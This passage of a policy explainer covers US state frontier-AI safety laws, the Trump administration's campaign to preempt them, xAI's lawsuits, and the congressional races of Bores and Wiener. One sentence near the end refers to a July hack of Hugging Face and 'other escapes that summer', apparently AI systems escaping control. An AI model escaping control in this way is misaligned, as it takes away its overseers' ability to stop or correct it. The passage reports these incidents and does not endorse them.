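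In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, argues that states can "create a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another, a strategy OpenAI calls reverse federalism. He also warns of "policy creep" if states add too much. A month later, OpenAI was warning that the Massachusetts proposal would cause confusion, according to Ryan (2026) in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic broke with the other two companies over the proposal.

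States that follow OpenAI's advice would get uniform rules, but they would no longer learn whether stricter rules work. Illinois added audits to the California model, and OpenAI now includes audits among the essential elements of a national standard. If Illinois had copied California, audits might not be on that list.

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the last step of OpenAI's plan could leave a period when neither state nor federal rules protect anyone. Congress could override the state laws in a day, but the federal system would take years to build. It relies on certified auditors and on methods for measuring loss of control and recursive self-improvement, none of which exist yet.

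### Two precedents

The classic case is car emissions, which California regulated before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California seek federal permission, called a waiver, to set stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

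Even so, California's rules did not always change the cars sold in other states. For years many carmakers built one version of a car for California and another for the other 49 states, because a different exhaust system cost less than cleaning up every car. California's power to set its own emissions rules also depends on Congress. In June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions canceling the federal waivers that allowed several of those rules, including one that phased out new gasoline cars, and California sued.

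An AI law on this model would let each state choose between the federal rules and California's. This would address much of the complaint about fifty different rulebooks while still letting California go beyond the federal rules. None of the main federal bills of 2026 took this approach.

Privacy law offers less hope that state action will push Congress to act. California's Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018, protects Californians even when a company handles their data in another state. Many companies found it easier to follow the law everywhere than to meet different standards, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine that regards this as a problem. Others kept separate versions for Californians, and many privacy policies still have a section for them.

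Other states then passed their own laws, and by 2025 around twenty had one. Most of them followed a 2021 Virginia law that was easier on businesses than California's, which shows that copying can spread a weaker rule as well as a strong one.

Congress never passed a general privacy law, even though companies asked for one. In 2022 a bipartisan bill cleared its House committee 53 to 2 but did not reach the floor. California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, whose seat Wiener won in 2026, objected that it would override their state's stronger protections. California's strong law gave its representatives a reason to block a weaker federal one, and the same could happen with AI.

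### Bills are not laws

The number of state AI bills is a poor measure of what companies have to obey, because most bills fail and many have nothing to do with AI companies. Opponents of state AI rules often cite it. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, which lobbies for startups, mentions more than 1,500 bills in 45 states that year.

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, of which 144, or about 12 percent, became law. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* defines "AI-related" broadly, including bills on study committees, education budgets and self-driving cars. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a count half as large as MultiState's that covers only bills on the private sector. Brookings tracked 386 bills up to October 20. Babwah Brennen, whose center at New York University uses its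 own definition, counted slightly more enacted laws than MultiState.

| What was counted in 2025 | Source | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced, defined broadly | MultiState | 1,208 |
| AI bills on the private sector introduced | IAPP | 589 |
| AI bills introduced by October 20 | Brookings | 386 |
| AI laws enacted | Babwah Brennen | 159 |
| AI-related laws enacted, defined broadly | MultiState | 144 |

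Only two of the laws enacted in 2025, California's and New York's, set general safety duties for frontier developers.

### What differing rules cost

CCIA, a trade group for technology and communications companies, argues that inconsistent state rules raise compliance costs and make it harder to develop new products (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* warns that companies could end up with 50 different safety standards, each with its own reporting agency. Engine thinks the main problem for startups is inconsistency rather than any single rule, since a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

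The logic is sound, but measurements of these costs are hard to find, and CCIA's announcement gives no figure. The complaint is weak for frontier safety laws, at least so far, because the three laws require nearly the same things and most of their duties apply only to the largest developers. A startup that builds a product on somebody else's model has almost no duties under any of them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

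The complaint is much stronger for chatbots. Babwah Brennen found that Republican-backed chatbot bills are more likely to require strict age checks and parental oversight. A chatbot that is legal in one state may therefore need changes in the next. In the invented example above, adjusting the chatbot by location cost $2 million. A company earning billions could easily pay that, but a startup earning $3 million could not, so it would have to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere or stay out of that state. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting small companies, as the frontier laws largely do, though a small company's chatbot can harm a child as badly as a large one's.

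### One state's voters deciding for everyone

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". The institute makes the same case in *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*. The venture capital firm a16z argues that many state bills would impose costs far outside the state that outweigh the benefits inside it. It also believes some would violate the Constitution, which is for the courts to decide.

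The objection that one state's rules can affect people who had no say in them is hard to dismiss, because it is strongest where the California effect works best. If a company changes the single model it offers nationwide to satisfy California, a Texan who dislikes the change cannot vote against the legislators responsible. A chatbot rule that applies only within the state does not raise this problem.

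But Texans would have no more say without any state law, since the companies would decide how much risk to take. A virus built with the help of a Californian company's model would also not stay in California, so people elsewhere benefit from the precautions as well as paying for them. And Congress, where Texans do have representatives, can replace California's rules whenever it agrees on its own. The objection is therefore a good argument for a federal law but a poor one for having no law at all.

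### National security and expertise

Thierer also fears that a "patchwork of confusing and costly" state policies would hold the United States back in its competition with China. Lehane, whose concern is narrower, thinks states should not make national security decisions for the whole country or carry out technical reviews that need federal experts and access to classified systems.

McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, disagrees that safety rules conflict with competitiveness. He argues that the United States can protect its lead by keeping American chips, cloud computing and models from helping China's AI industry, which would leave it room to regulate at home. His argument depends on those controls working. In any case, publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents take up very little of a frontier developer's budget. Thierer's argument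 would be stronger against a state that ordered long delays before each release.

Lehane is right that no state can match the federal government's access to secret intelligence, which is a good reason to leave testing models for weapons risks to CAISI. The three enacted laws do so. Illinois comes closest to testing, but its auditors check only whether a company keeps its own promises.

Others doubt that state legislators understand AI well enough to regulate it. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that legislators have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of their bills. Dougherty reported that in Illinois, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

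California is a partial exception, because Newsom's working group of academics and other experts studied the subject before the legislature passed SB 53. A state with few experts can also benefit from that work by copying the law, although it would copy any mistakes too. TechNet's objection is better founded, because the auditing profession that Illinois needs barely exists. MultiState noted that Illinois left about a year and a half to build it. A federal audit law would face the same shortage of auditors.

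### Developers abroad

State rules may bind American companies but not their foreign competitors. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download. It reportedly trained the model for about $6 million, although CSIS thinks the full cost was much higher.

The California effect gives a state little power over a developer that offers its model for download and earns almost no revenue in that state. The developer loses almost nothing by ignoring the state's market, and people who have already downloaded the model can keep using it. California's revenue threshold would also exempt such a developer from most duties.

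Legislators have tried to write rules for cheap but capable models. According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's output, if the computing cost at least $5 million. New York dropped this provision. Michigan's bill would cover any model that cost more than $5 million in computing, provided its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. The European Union's AI Office can apply the strictest rules to individual smaller models, and CSIS suggests that Michigan consider something similar.

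Better definitions would bring more foreign models under the law, but a state attorney general would still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office, staff or bank account in the country. The federal government has stronger tools, such as trade restrictions and diplomacy, but even it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

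## How the federal government has tried to override state AI laws

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told federal agencies to oppose state AI laws through lawsuits, conditions on grants, and federal policies that might override them. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have struck down a state AI law as a result of these efforts. But AI bills failed in at least two Republican states after the White House objected to them.

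### What the order asked for

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that fifty sets of rules are hard on startups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. It sets a goal of one "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress passes one, federal agencies are to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

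Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to a tally by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, published the tally in June.

| Tool | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; the department has backed xAI in two lawsuits |
| Commerce Department list of onerous state laws | March 11 | No list known |
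| Broadband money withheld from states on the list | March 11 | No state known to have lost money over an AI law |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on deceptive AI | March 11 | Proposed in July; no final version known |
| Federal Communications Commission standard on AI disclosure | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
| Proposal for a federal law | None | Released in March |

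Two of these tools were the order's most direct threats to frontier safety laws like SB 53, and both stalled. The Commerce Department's list had to include any state law that requires developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, then had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Because there was no list, the FCC's deadline never began to run.

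Even with a list, the FCC would have struggled, because statutes about communications networks don't clearly let it decide what an AI developer must publish.

### The task force and Colorado's law

In the 2026 memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, Attorney General Pam Bondi created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating it changed nobody's legal duties. The Commerce Department was supposed to refer a state law to the Justice Department, which would then sue, and a court would have to issue an order against the law.

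The Justice Department acted without waiting for a referral, starting with the only state law that Trump's order mentions, a 2024 Colorado act on "algorithmic discrimination". The act required developers of AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado in the federal district court there on April 9 to block the state's AI law. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, the company cited the First Amendment, the dormant Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. About two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing only equal protection. In its press release, the department objected that the law made companies prevent even unintentional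 differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later, according to WLF's tally. Jung counts this as the task force's first win. It was a win in practice, but the court had not decided whether the act was constitutional.

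The legislature then replaced the act. The new bill, SB 26-189, passed the state House 57 to 6 on May 9 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The bill drops the ban on algorithmic discrimination and gives consumers information and rights when automated systems help make decisions about them.

The lawsuit was only one cause of the repeal. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about the act when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had postponed it in 2025, months before Trump's order. Colorado would probably have weakened the act anyway. The pending lawsuit and the approaching June deadline gave legislators good reason to finish quickly.

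Colorado's case is also a poor guide to what would happen to SB 53. The Justice Department's argument depended on how Colorado's act dealt with race and sex, which SB 53 does not address. Jung adds that the department relied on a private company to bring the case and would have more difficulty suing alone. A company can show that a state law will cost it money, but the federal government has to show some injury of its own.

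In November 2026, the Justice Department took on other AI work by forming a second task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The group is also the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

### Withholding broadband money

In 2021, Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program to bring fast internet to places without it. About $21 billion remained after the states had planned their networks. Trump's order would make states with onerous AI laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for the BEAD money that does not pay for building networks.

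That qualification matters because the Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. The order seems written to meet this requirement, since it directs the Commerce Department to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband construction. The connection is thin, because a law that requires OpenAI to publish a safety framework does not make it harder to lay cable in a rural county.

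The order also told every agency to consider attaching conditions to its other discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep its money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. These conditions could reach much further than the broadband condition, and an agreement would in effect suspend a state law without action by a court or Congress. No state is known to have signed one over an AI law.

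The broadband condition stalled over the definition of "onerous". In February 2026 an official at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, said it was trying to narrow the term. In March the agency delayed its guidance on the leftover money, StateScoop reported. At the end of June, NTIA head Arielle Roth promised new guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In early September the agency directed some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service, but said further guidance on other uses was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

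The federal government still approved Illinois's main broadband plan by early September, two months after the state enacted its frontier law, although Illinois was the last of the 56 states and territories to get approval. The order's condition did not cover money for building networks, so the approval did not test it.

A separate dispute, over internet regulation rather than AI, shows how a state might respond if the condition is ever imposed. On November 3, California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD money and wrote to the Commerce Department that the grant's terms were vague and did not override state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that advocacy groups had urged California to refuse the money and that the administration gave the letter little weight. The disagreement is likely to remain unresolved unless someone sues.

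### The July proposal on algorithmic discrimination

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, it proposed the policy statement that Trump's order had required. The FTC argues that customers expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that secretly adjusts those answers to serve an ideological aim is deceiving them, which federal law forbids. In its view, a state law that pushes companies to make such adjustments conflicts with federal law and is invalid to that extent.

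In its announcement, the FTC used Colorado's act as its example and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". By then Colorado had repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination, as Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out. Stateline asked the agency which other state or city laws violated federal law and got no answer.

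The argument has a gap even for the old Colorado act. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would pursue companies that distort outputs toward *undisclosed* objectives. Suppose a company adjusts its software for ranking job applicants so that it doesn't unfairly reject older people. If the company tells its customers about the adjustment, it has obeyed the state law without deceiving anyone. The two laws conflict only if the state also requires the company to hide the adjustment.

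EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the agency it lacks authority to preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. EFF also argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment because federal officials would judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Stateline that the statement's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

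Kenney's description seems right. An agency uses a policy statement to explain to companies how it intends to use its powers, but courts do not have to accept its view of preemption. The proposal also has little bearing on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not require developers to change their models' outputs.

### The March framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House released its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which recommended that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". Under the framework, states could not regulate how companies develop AI or penalize developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. They would keep their general laws, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over their own governments' use of AI. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

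SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers, so a law that followed the framework closely would probably have displaced both without creating a comparable federal regulator. Congress has not passed such a law. By December, all three leading federal bills would have created a new regulator and left stronger state laws in place, which was the opposite of what the White House had asked for.

Jung, writing for WLF, saw the framework as a change of strategy, from lawsuits to legislation in Congress. This made sense for the administration because a federal statute could override dozens of state laws at once, while a lawsuit can take years to remove one.

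### The dormant Commerce Clause

Since Congress has not preempted state AI laws, opponents have to argue that the Constitution itself forbids them. One of their two main arguments relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court has long held that this also limits what states may do, even when Congress has passed no law.

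Courts usually strike down a state law that favors local businesses over those from other states. They can also strike down a law that treats both alike, but only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

The Supreme Court made the argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork but raise almost none of it, so farmers in other states would bear nearly all the cost. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. All nine justices rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid if its main effects fall outside the state. The producers also argued that the law's burdens on interstate commerce outweighed its benefits. They lost on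 that claim by only 5 to 4, and a majority of the justices kept the balancing test for future cases.

A duty to publish a safety framework looks easier to defend than the pork law. SB 53 does not favor Californian companies, and it burdens them most because so many frontier developers are based there. Writing a document costs a large developer very little, and the company can sell the same model in every state. A challenger could object that SB 53 is not limited to models sold or used in California. New York's law is safer on this point because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

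The argument would be stronger against a ban on releasing unsafe models, such as the one in SB 1047. A developer with a single national model might have to withhold it from the whole country or train another one for California. Even then, a judge would have to decide that this burden clearly outweighed the benefit of preventing mass casualties, and few judges would be eager to weigh the two.

### The First Amendment

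The other argument is based on the First Amendment, which stops the government from censoring people and also limits its power to make them speak. A law that compels speech on a disputed subject must usually pass a very demanding test. Courts are much more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose plain facts about its own products, as on a food label.

The outcome of the case could depend on which legal test applies to a safety framework. Much of what SB 53 requires a company to disclose is factual, including how it tests its models, whether outsiders took part, and how it protects model weights, but other parts call for judgment. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and a developer could object that the state is forcing it to take a public position on that dispute.

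This objection has a precedent. In 2024 a federal appeals court whose rulings bind California's federal courts blocked part of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The social network X had argued that the state was making it speak about controversial subjects. X won even though the law left it free to choose its own policies, so California might not succeed by arguing that SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework.

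California's better answer is that SB 53 concerns the safety of a product, while the social media law concerned opinions about political speech. A drug company also has to use judgment when it describes side effects, and few people think this makes warning labels unconstitutional. This answer would probably succeed, but the First Amendment is still the more serious of the two threats to SB 53. The confidential incident reports would be easier to defend than the published framework, because in them the company tells the state what happened rather than addressing the public.

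### How the cases have gone

White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* notes that AI companies are usually defendants in court, but some have begun to sue over new state laws. xAI brought all three cases discussed here.

| State law | Court | Filed | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's duty to publish a summary of training data | Federal district court, Central District of California | December 2025 | Injunction refused, March 2026 |
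| Colorado's algorithmic discrimination act | Federal district court, Colorado | April 9, 2026 | Enforcement blocked after the state agreed to a pause; act later replaced |
| Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools | Federal district court, Minnesota | July 27, 2026 | Injunction refused, September 4; xAI appealed |

The California case most closely resembles a challenge to SB 53, because it also involves a law that requires developers to publish information. AB 2013 makes them post a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI argued that this would reveal its trade secrets and compel it to speak. The judge refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling is provisional, but it suggests that a developer cannot defeat a disclosure law just by calling it compelled speech.

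Minnesota's law prohibits the owners of websites, apps and software from letting users make fake nude images of real people, and sets penalties of up to $500,000. A company can be liable even if it did not know what a user was doing. xAI said its rules already banned such images, but argued that the law restricted too much lawful speech.

The Justice Department filed a statement in the case on August 18. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no side on the injunction, but argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The choice of case was surprising, because legislators of both parties dislike nudify tools. Trump's order exempts child safety laws from the proposal it requested for Congress, but not from lawsuits.

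Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed to sue. He also found that xAI faced no irreparable harm and that the public interest favored the state "steeply", according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not say whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

None of these cases concerns SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and no challenge to either law was known as of early December 2026. Companies have good reasons not to sue. The largest developers already published safety frameworks, so they would struggle to show that SB 53 harms them, and OpenAI has asked California to make the law stricter. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. It would also be awkward for the Justice Department to challenge a requirement to publish safety plans while the White House is telling the same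 companies to hire outside auditors.

### Pressure on Republican states

The administration had more success stopping state bills before they passed than overriding laws already enacted. In early 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish public safety and child protection plans, and would have protected whistleblowers. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leadership that it opposed the bill outright and considered it unfixable. The bill did not become law.

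The letter had no legal force, but it made clear to Republican legislators that voting for the bill meant opposing a president popular with their voters. Utah could also lose federal grants.

Louisiana legislators halted several AI bills after the White House threatened the state's broadband funding, according to *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD*, a Broadband Breakfast article reposted on longform.social. The Commerce Department had not yet said which AI laws counted as onerous. The tactic predates the order and can work on Democrats too. In 2025 Tasha Boerner, a Democrat in California's Assembly, dropped a bill requiring cheap internet plans because she feared it would put the state's $1.86 billion in BEAD broadband money at risk.

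Ron DeSantis was harder to pressure because he was in his last year as governor and did not face reelection. In December 2025 he proposed an "AI bill of rights" for Florida, with protections for children who use chatbots, and he kept defending it after Trump's order. The Florida Senate passed a version, but the House, whose leaders preferred to leave AI to the federal government, did not vote on it in the 2026 regular session. Those leaders could cite Trump's position to justify refusing, but they were also feuding with DeSantis over other matters, so the bill might have failed anyway.

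### How much the campaign deterred

The campaign deterred some bills but undid few existing laws. Of the laws discussed here, only Colorado's was replaced, and the state's own legislature replaced it before it took effect. Jung, who wants a single federal standard, concluded in June that states "remain in the driver's seat".

Democratic states mostly carried on despite Trump's order. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it. She had already negotiated a much weaker version of the bill, but industry had been lobbying for one since the summer, and there is no evidence that the order changed the terms. In 2026, Illinois passed a stricter law than either New York's or California's. State attorneys general were not deterred either. IAPP reported that on October 14, eight of them filed coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its products.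 They sued under general consumer protection laws, which are much harder to target in a campaign against AI statutes.

Utah and Louisiana are the best evidence of deterrence, but they probably understate it, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. The administration's failure to publish its list may even have helped deter states. Most states would have learned from a list that their laws were safe, whereas an undefined threat to "onerous" laws gave every cautious legislator a reason to wait.

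Federal pressure may also have affected which subjects states chose. Tyler Thompson, a lawyer who tracks technology law, told Stateline that he expected states to turn to narrower issues with support from both parties, such as deepfakes, children's safety and companion chatbots. The laws of 2026 fit this forecast, as both Republican and Democratic states passed chatbot laws, while the three states with general safety duties for frontier developers are all run by Democrats. Chatbots were the easier subject anyway, but a Republican legislator in Utah had tried to regulate frontier developers, which suggests that the White House made a difference.

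## State legislators who ran for Congress on AI safety

Two of the legislators whose laws Trump's order threatened also ran for Congress on AI safety. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district on June 23, 2026. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won California's 11th district, in San Francisco, on November 3. In both races the main opponent also wanted to regulate AI companies, so voters had little chance to endorse or reject AI safety.

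Bores and Wiener announced their campaigns in the same week of October 2025, both in districts so Democratic that the real contest was between Democrats. In New York, only registered Democrats can vote in the Democratic primary, so Bores had to win in June with a fairly small electorate. California puts every candidate on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the general election, whatever their party. Wiener therefore faced another Democrat in November, when everyone registered to vote in the district could take part.

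When the campaigns began, Transformer expected them to show whether tech money would crush a candidate who ran on AI safety or whether such a candidate could draw on committed supporters. Both happened to Bores to some extent.

### Bores in New York

Bores raised $1.2 million on the first day, which Transformer thought was the fastest start ever for a House candidate. Posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, had urged readers to donate to both candidates, and many replied that they were giving the maximum of about $7,000. About 170 donors giving that much would raise $1.2 million, so a small, wealthy movement can launch a campaign, though few of its members can vote in any one district. By February 2026, three-quarters of Bores's donations had come from outside New York, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

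That month, Bores published an eight-point plan for federal AI policy. It would "nationalize" the RAISE Act, including the independent safety testing requirements that New York had dropped. The federal government would also talk to China and other countries developing AI, and prepare for development going badly wrong, for example by creating a kill switch. Bores thought most Americans already wanted a say in AI and that Democrats had failed to offer them one.

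Bores tied AI to a broader complaint about money in politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC network whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent more than $1 million against him between November and mid-February. Bores said its attack ads ran so often that he saw them on the television in his local deli. The ads made it easy for him to press this complaint and to campaign as the candidate the AI industry wanted to stop.

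In February, a new political committee began running ads for Bores. All the money it had received by the end of 2025 came from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee. Transformer also noted questions about whether Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, was illegally coordinating with his campaign.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the New York Assembly and a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. A moratorium would probably hurt the AI industry more than a duty to publish safety plans would.

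### What Leading the Future achieved

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Axios that attacks on Bores by the super PAC Leading the Future had backfired. He said Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin also thought it telling that the super PAC did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework for AI.

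Calvin is an ally of Bores, and his explanation is hard to test. Bores entered a nine-candidate race as a state legislator unknown to many voters, and such candidates often rise in the polls once they start spending money. The attacks may also have made him well known in the winter and then lost him a few thousand votes in June, which was enough to defeat him.

Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of the RAISE Act out of Congress, because Lasher won the general election and takes office in January. The group may have had more success in frightening other politicians, if that was its aim. Transformer predicted in February that a defeat for Bores would make other Democrats more fearful of regulating AI. Democrats in Congress were proposing much stricter bills by December, which does not fit that prediction well. But the hack of Hugging Face in July and the other escapes that summer gave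 them new reasons to do so, and some who would otherwise have spoken up may have stayed quiet.

Bores has continued to work on federal policy since his defeat. In September he was one of five individuals who signed the safety groups' letter to Senate leaders.

### Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener entered the race while Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, still held the seat. She then decided to retire and endorsed Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. KQED reported in 2024 that Pelosi had criticized Wiener's SB 1047, though that doesn't mean AI was the reason for her endorsement.

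Wiener finished first in the June primary and Chan second, according to the election-night count in Barmann (2026), *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot*. They eliminated Saikat Chakrabarti, a former software engineer and congressional aide who had tried to outdo Wiener on AI safety. In February, Chakrabarti publicly asked why Anthropic had released its model Claude Opus 4.6 if it was so concerned about keeping AI under control. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Transformer, thought this might be the first attempt to make frontier AI governance a campaign issue.

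Wiener told Mission Local (2026) in May that the country would ideally have federal standards for AI and federal rules on data privacy and social media. He was the only one of the three leading candidates who did not take part in Mission Local's separate interviews on AI and technology.

AI became more prominent as the election approached. Pho (2026) reports in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that the campaigns had to prepare their canvassers for new questions. Voters had previously asked general questions about where the candidates stood on AI, but on September 8 an Anthropic researcher's "public flameout" spread alarm that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

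AI was also a central issue in the candidates' televised debate on October 1, covered in Miller (2026), *Two progressives, one congressional seat*. Both candidates rejected Trump's suggestion that AI companies could regulate themselves. Wiener claimed that several states had "copied and pasted" his law, which is roughly true of New York and Illinois. He accused Chan of criticizing without ever having worked on AI safety. Chan, who repeatedly questioned Wiener's independence, answered by pointing to a 2024 San Francisco law that banned landlords from using AI to set rents. That was a weak answer, because another supervisor had written the law and by August 2026 the city had not enforced it against anyone. But a city supervisor has far fewer opportunities than a state senator to regulate frontier developers.

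*Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race* (Gilman and Zhou, 2026) reported a large early lead for Wiener on election night. Chan conceded the next day because she no longer saw a path to victory, according to Lopez. Such an early concession, in a state that takes weeks to count its votes, suggests that Wiener's lead was comfortable, although Lotz later called the race tight.

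| | Alex Bores | Scott Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| State law | RAISE Act | SB 53 |
| District | New York's 12th, in Manhattan | California's 11th, in San Francisco |
| Deciding election | Democratic primary, June 2026 | General election, November 2026 |
| Main opponent | Micah Lasher | Connie Chan |
| Opponent's position on AI | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act; wants a data center moratorium | Opposes leaving companies to regulate themselves |
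| AI money in the race | Over $1 million against Bores by February; out-of-state donors and an Anthropic employee in favor | Over $3 million in favor of Wiener from a group that Anthropic helps fund |
| Result | Lost narrowly | Won |

### How little the results say about AI safety

A vote for Lasher in June is almost no evidence of what the voter thought of the RAISE Act, because even a Manhattan Democrat who cared only about passing strong AI safety rules could have chosen him without giving up the policy. Such a voter might still have preferred Bores, who knew the subject better and had made it the center of his campaign. Bores's defeat would be much better evidence against running on AI safety if Lasher had promised to repeal the act.

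The result suggests at most that expertise on AI did not outweigh Lasher's advantages, such as his ties to Nadler. It was also only one election, decided by a small margin. If a few thousand people had voted differently, the press would have reported on the power of AI safety as a campaign issue, although public opinion would have been practically the same.

Wiener's victory is weak evidence in the other direction. Chan agreed with him that the industry needed regulation, and he had large advantages unrelated to AI. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, found that at least $18 million was spent backing Wiener, compared with $5 million for Chan. He had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for almost ten years and passed more than 100 laws on many subjects, most famously housing. Waldron (2026), in *Maps*, adds that he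 won by large margins in the parts of the city where many people voted. An experienced state senator with more than three times his opponent's money would be expected to win even if he had never written about AI. His victory is more impressive mainly because Pelosi endorsed Chan.

Both districts are unusually rich, urban and Democratic, and San Francisco is home to several of the largest AI companies. Voters there often hear about AI, and a message that works with them might bore or puzzle voters in rural Ohio.

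Both candidates were known nationally for trying to regulate frontier AI, and one won while the other came close. Axios concluded from the June results that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic", and Wiener's victory fits this. But the two races don't show that the issue wins votes. Testing that would require a race between a supporter of strict AI rules and an opponent who rejected them, with similar experience and money on both sides.

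Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill the White House opposed in February, provides a little evidence from the other party. Axios reported that he won his race for the Utah state Senate in June after months of openly defying the administration on AI and attacking the influence of AI super PACs. His win is weak evidence about congressional races because he ran for state office, but it shows that a Republican could oppose Trump on AI and still win among Utah's Republican voters.

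### The money from a group funded by Anthropic

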